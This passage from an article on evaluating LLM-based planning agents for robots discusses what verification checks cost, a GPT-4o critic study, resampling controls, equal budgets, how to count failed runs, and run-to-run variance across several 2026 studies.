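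A check that catches 80% of spills leaves 4 per 1,000 tasks. A second check that catches 80% of those leaves 0.8, which is within the limit. But if both checks rely on the same camera image, an error in the cup's position may cause both to miss the same spill. If the second check then catches only 40% of the remaining spills, 2.4 are left. Adding a different source of information, such as a second camera, may therefore help more than adding a similar check.

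The two checks might take 8 seconds together and wrongly reject 30% of safe pours. If replanning after each wrong rejection takes 10 seconds, the checks add about 11 seconds per task. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) calculates how large the loss from one wrongly accepted result has to be for a safeguard to break even. For these checks, the break-even loss is about nine and a half minutes per spill. Cleaning up could take that long, and a burn would be far worse.

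Doubling the false-negative rate to 60% would add only about 3 seconds per task. That short delay is worth accepting to prevent a burn, but the same rate would make self-critique a poor choice in the kitchen example.

The robot should run these checks just before it pours, since someone may move the cup after an earlier check. It also needs a way to stop if the cup moves during the pour. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that checking a plan cannot replace safeguards on the robot's movement commands when conditions change.

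### GPT-4o with and without a critic

The numbers in these examples are guesses that an engineer would have to replace with measurements. In the October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, a critic did little to prevent impossible actions. The study shows what such measurements can and can't establish.

Besides the 40 solvable tasks, the researchers wrote ten impossible ones. The models received the rules and the situation in ordinary English, while a hidden PDDL file determined which actions were possible. In one setup the model wrote a complete plan, and in the other it acted one step at a time. These are the results for GPT-4o, with the last column dividing the total cost by the number of tasks that it solved or correctly identified as impossible:

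| Method | Solved, out of 40 | Identified as impossible, out of 10 | Cost per episode | Cost per correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct plan | 23 | 1 | 0.53¢ | 1.1¢ |
| Plan after written reasoning | 31 | 3 | 1.65¢ | 2.4¢ |
| ReAct | 16 | 4 | 11.06¢ | 27.7¢ |
| ReAct with a critic | 14 | 0 | 11.89¢ | 42.5¢ |

ReAct cost 21 times as much as direct planning and solved seven fewer tasks. The step-by-step setup didn't make this inevitable, because an agent could have requested all the information about the task in four calls, written a complete plan and carried it out within the call limit. The test also ended each attempt at the first impossible action. That is sensible for a robot that might break something, but too strict for one that finds a fridge closed and can open it. The researchers acknowledge that reporting such errors and letting the attempt continue would have favoured the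 step-by-step agents.

Adding the critic cost another 0.83 cents per episode, and GPT-4o solved two fewer tasks with it. Because there were only 40 solvable tasks, a difference had to be at least nine tasks to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The result is therefore no evidence that the critic helped, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

With GPT-4o, token counts alone would have given the wrong cost ranking. The critic version used slightly fewer tokens than ReAct (39,100 compared with 40,200) but cost more because a larger share of them were output tokens.

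The study also lacks an important control, which is to generate many direct plans and have a validator pick out a valid one. GPT-4o could have written about 20 direct plans for the price of one ReAct episode. The researchers recommend using a validator to block impossible actions before they run, but they didn't test whether agents would then recover.

All four models were older and none was a reasoning model, which further limits the conclusions. A reasoning model might make fewer mistakes for a critic to catch, but it might also be a better critic, and it would probably use more tokens per call. The costs and success rates therefore don't show whether a critic is worth its cost with the models of late 2026.

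### Resampling as a control

A loop that allows several attempts should be compared with plain resampling under the same verifier and budget. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) makes this comparison with small programming models. The smallest Qwen model solved 56.6% of problems on its first attempt and 68.8% with up to eight retries that showed it the failed program and the test results. It solved 74.9% when each retry repeated only the original prompt. Measured against the first attempt alone, the feedback would appear to add 12.2 percentage points, but it did 6.1 points worse than resampling.

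Verma's explanation is that a model shown its failed program tends to repeat it. Across the three Qwen models, 33% to 68% of such retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. The disadvantage of showing the model its failed program almost disappeared in the largest of the three, so the result may not apply to a strong planner.

Testing several kinds of feedback can show which part of a feedback loop helps. *GraphInstruct* (2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini on a graph-generation task. A verdict alone accounted for 75% of the total improvement over retrying without verification. Adding the type of error, and then full details, accounted for the rest. A robotics team could compare resampling, a verdict alone, and a verdict with the reason for the failure, using the same validator each time.

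Changing the model can also be a strong control. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that started with a cheap model on Python problems and switched to more expensive ones only when a program failed its tests. This was more accurate than one published agent and cost less than half as much. Another simple method, which retried with gradually more random output, was about as accurate as the best published agent.

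### Equal budgets and complete costs

The budget in a comparison should limit whatever is scarce, such as robot steps, seconds or dollars. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, gave every method the same number of basic actions, even though its method could start several actions with one command. It also reported calls by type. Its main model made 5.3 calls per successful task, compared with 18.7 for ReAct. But smaller supporting calls brought its total to 17.0, so counting only the main calls would have exaggerated the reduction.

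An equal total budget can still put one method at a disadvantage. In a pilot study of question answering, *VReAct* (2026) divided a budget of 12 steps among four subtasks. Each subtask had three steps, just enough to search once, read and answer. Only one of the 12 runs that followed a plan was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 that didn't. The researchers attribute many of these failures to the divided budget, so the comparison is weak evidence about planning itself.

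Researchers should also report which checks were active during a test. *Agentic Robotics* (2026) gives the example of CaP-X, a system that can connect to planning services but ran without collision-aware motion planning in its reported test on one benchmark. The score from that test would not show how well such planning works.

The total should also include setup. Kapoor and colleagues spent money in advance to find shorter prompts for a question-answering system, which saved money overall only after 1,350 tasks. In the tabletop example, the motion planner saves about 2 seconds per plan. If an engineer spends ten hours modelling the table for it, recovering that time takes about 18,000 plans.

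### Failed tasks and repeated runs

Leaving out failed runs can change which method looks more efficient. *M-Plan* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with another, HiPlan, on a set of planning tasks. With Qwen3-32B, HiPlan took 13.5 steps per successful run and M-Plan took 15.4, but HiPlan succeeded in 22.2% of runs, compared with 52.8% for M-Plan. Dividing all the steps, including those in failed runs, by the number of successes gives about 119 for HiPlan and 42 for M-Plan.

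Plan lengths are easier to compare on tasks that every method solved. Göbel and colleagues calculated success rates on all 102 Blocksworld problems, but compared plan lengths only on the 49 that all four methods solved. On those 49, choosing one action at a time in the simulator didn't produce shorter plans than writing the whole plan at once.

Repeated runs are necessary because the same agent's score can vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested programming agents ten times each on 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the models were set to always choose the most likely token.

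The test also needs enough tasks to detect a real difference. If two methods get different results on 20% of tasks and one is truly ten points better, a standard test needs about 150 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the same 20% but a five-point difference, it needs about 600. Researchers should also finalize their prompts before the final test, as *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) did before running every method three times on ALFWorld and other benchmarks.

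An average success rate also doesn't show how consistently a robot succeeds. One of the programming agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure is relevant when a validator can choose among plans before the robot moves, while the 15.5% figure is more informative for a robot that has to carry soup to the table every evening.
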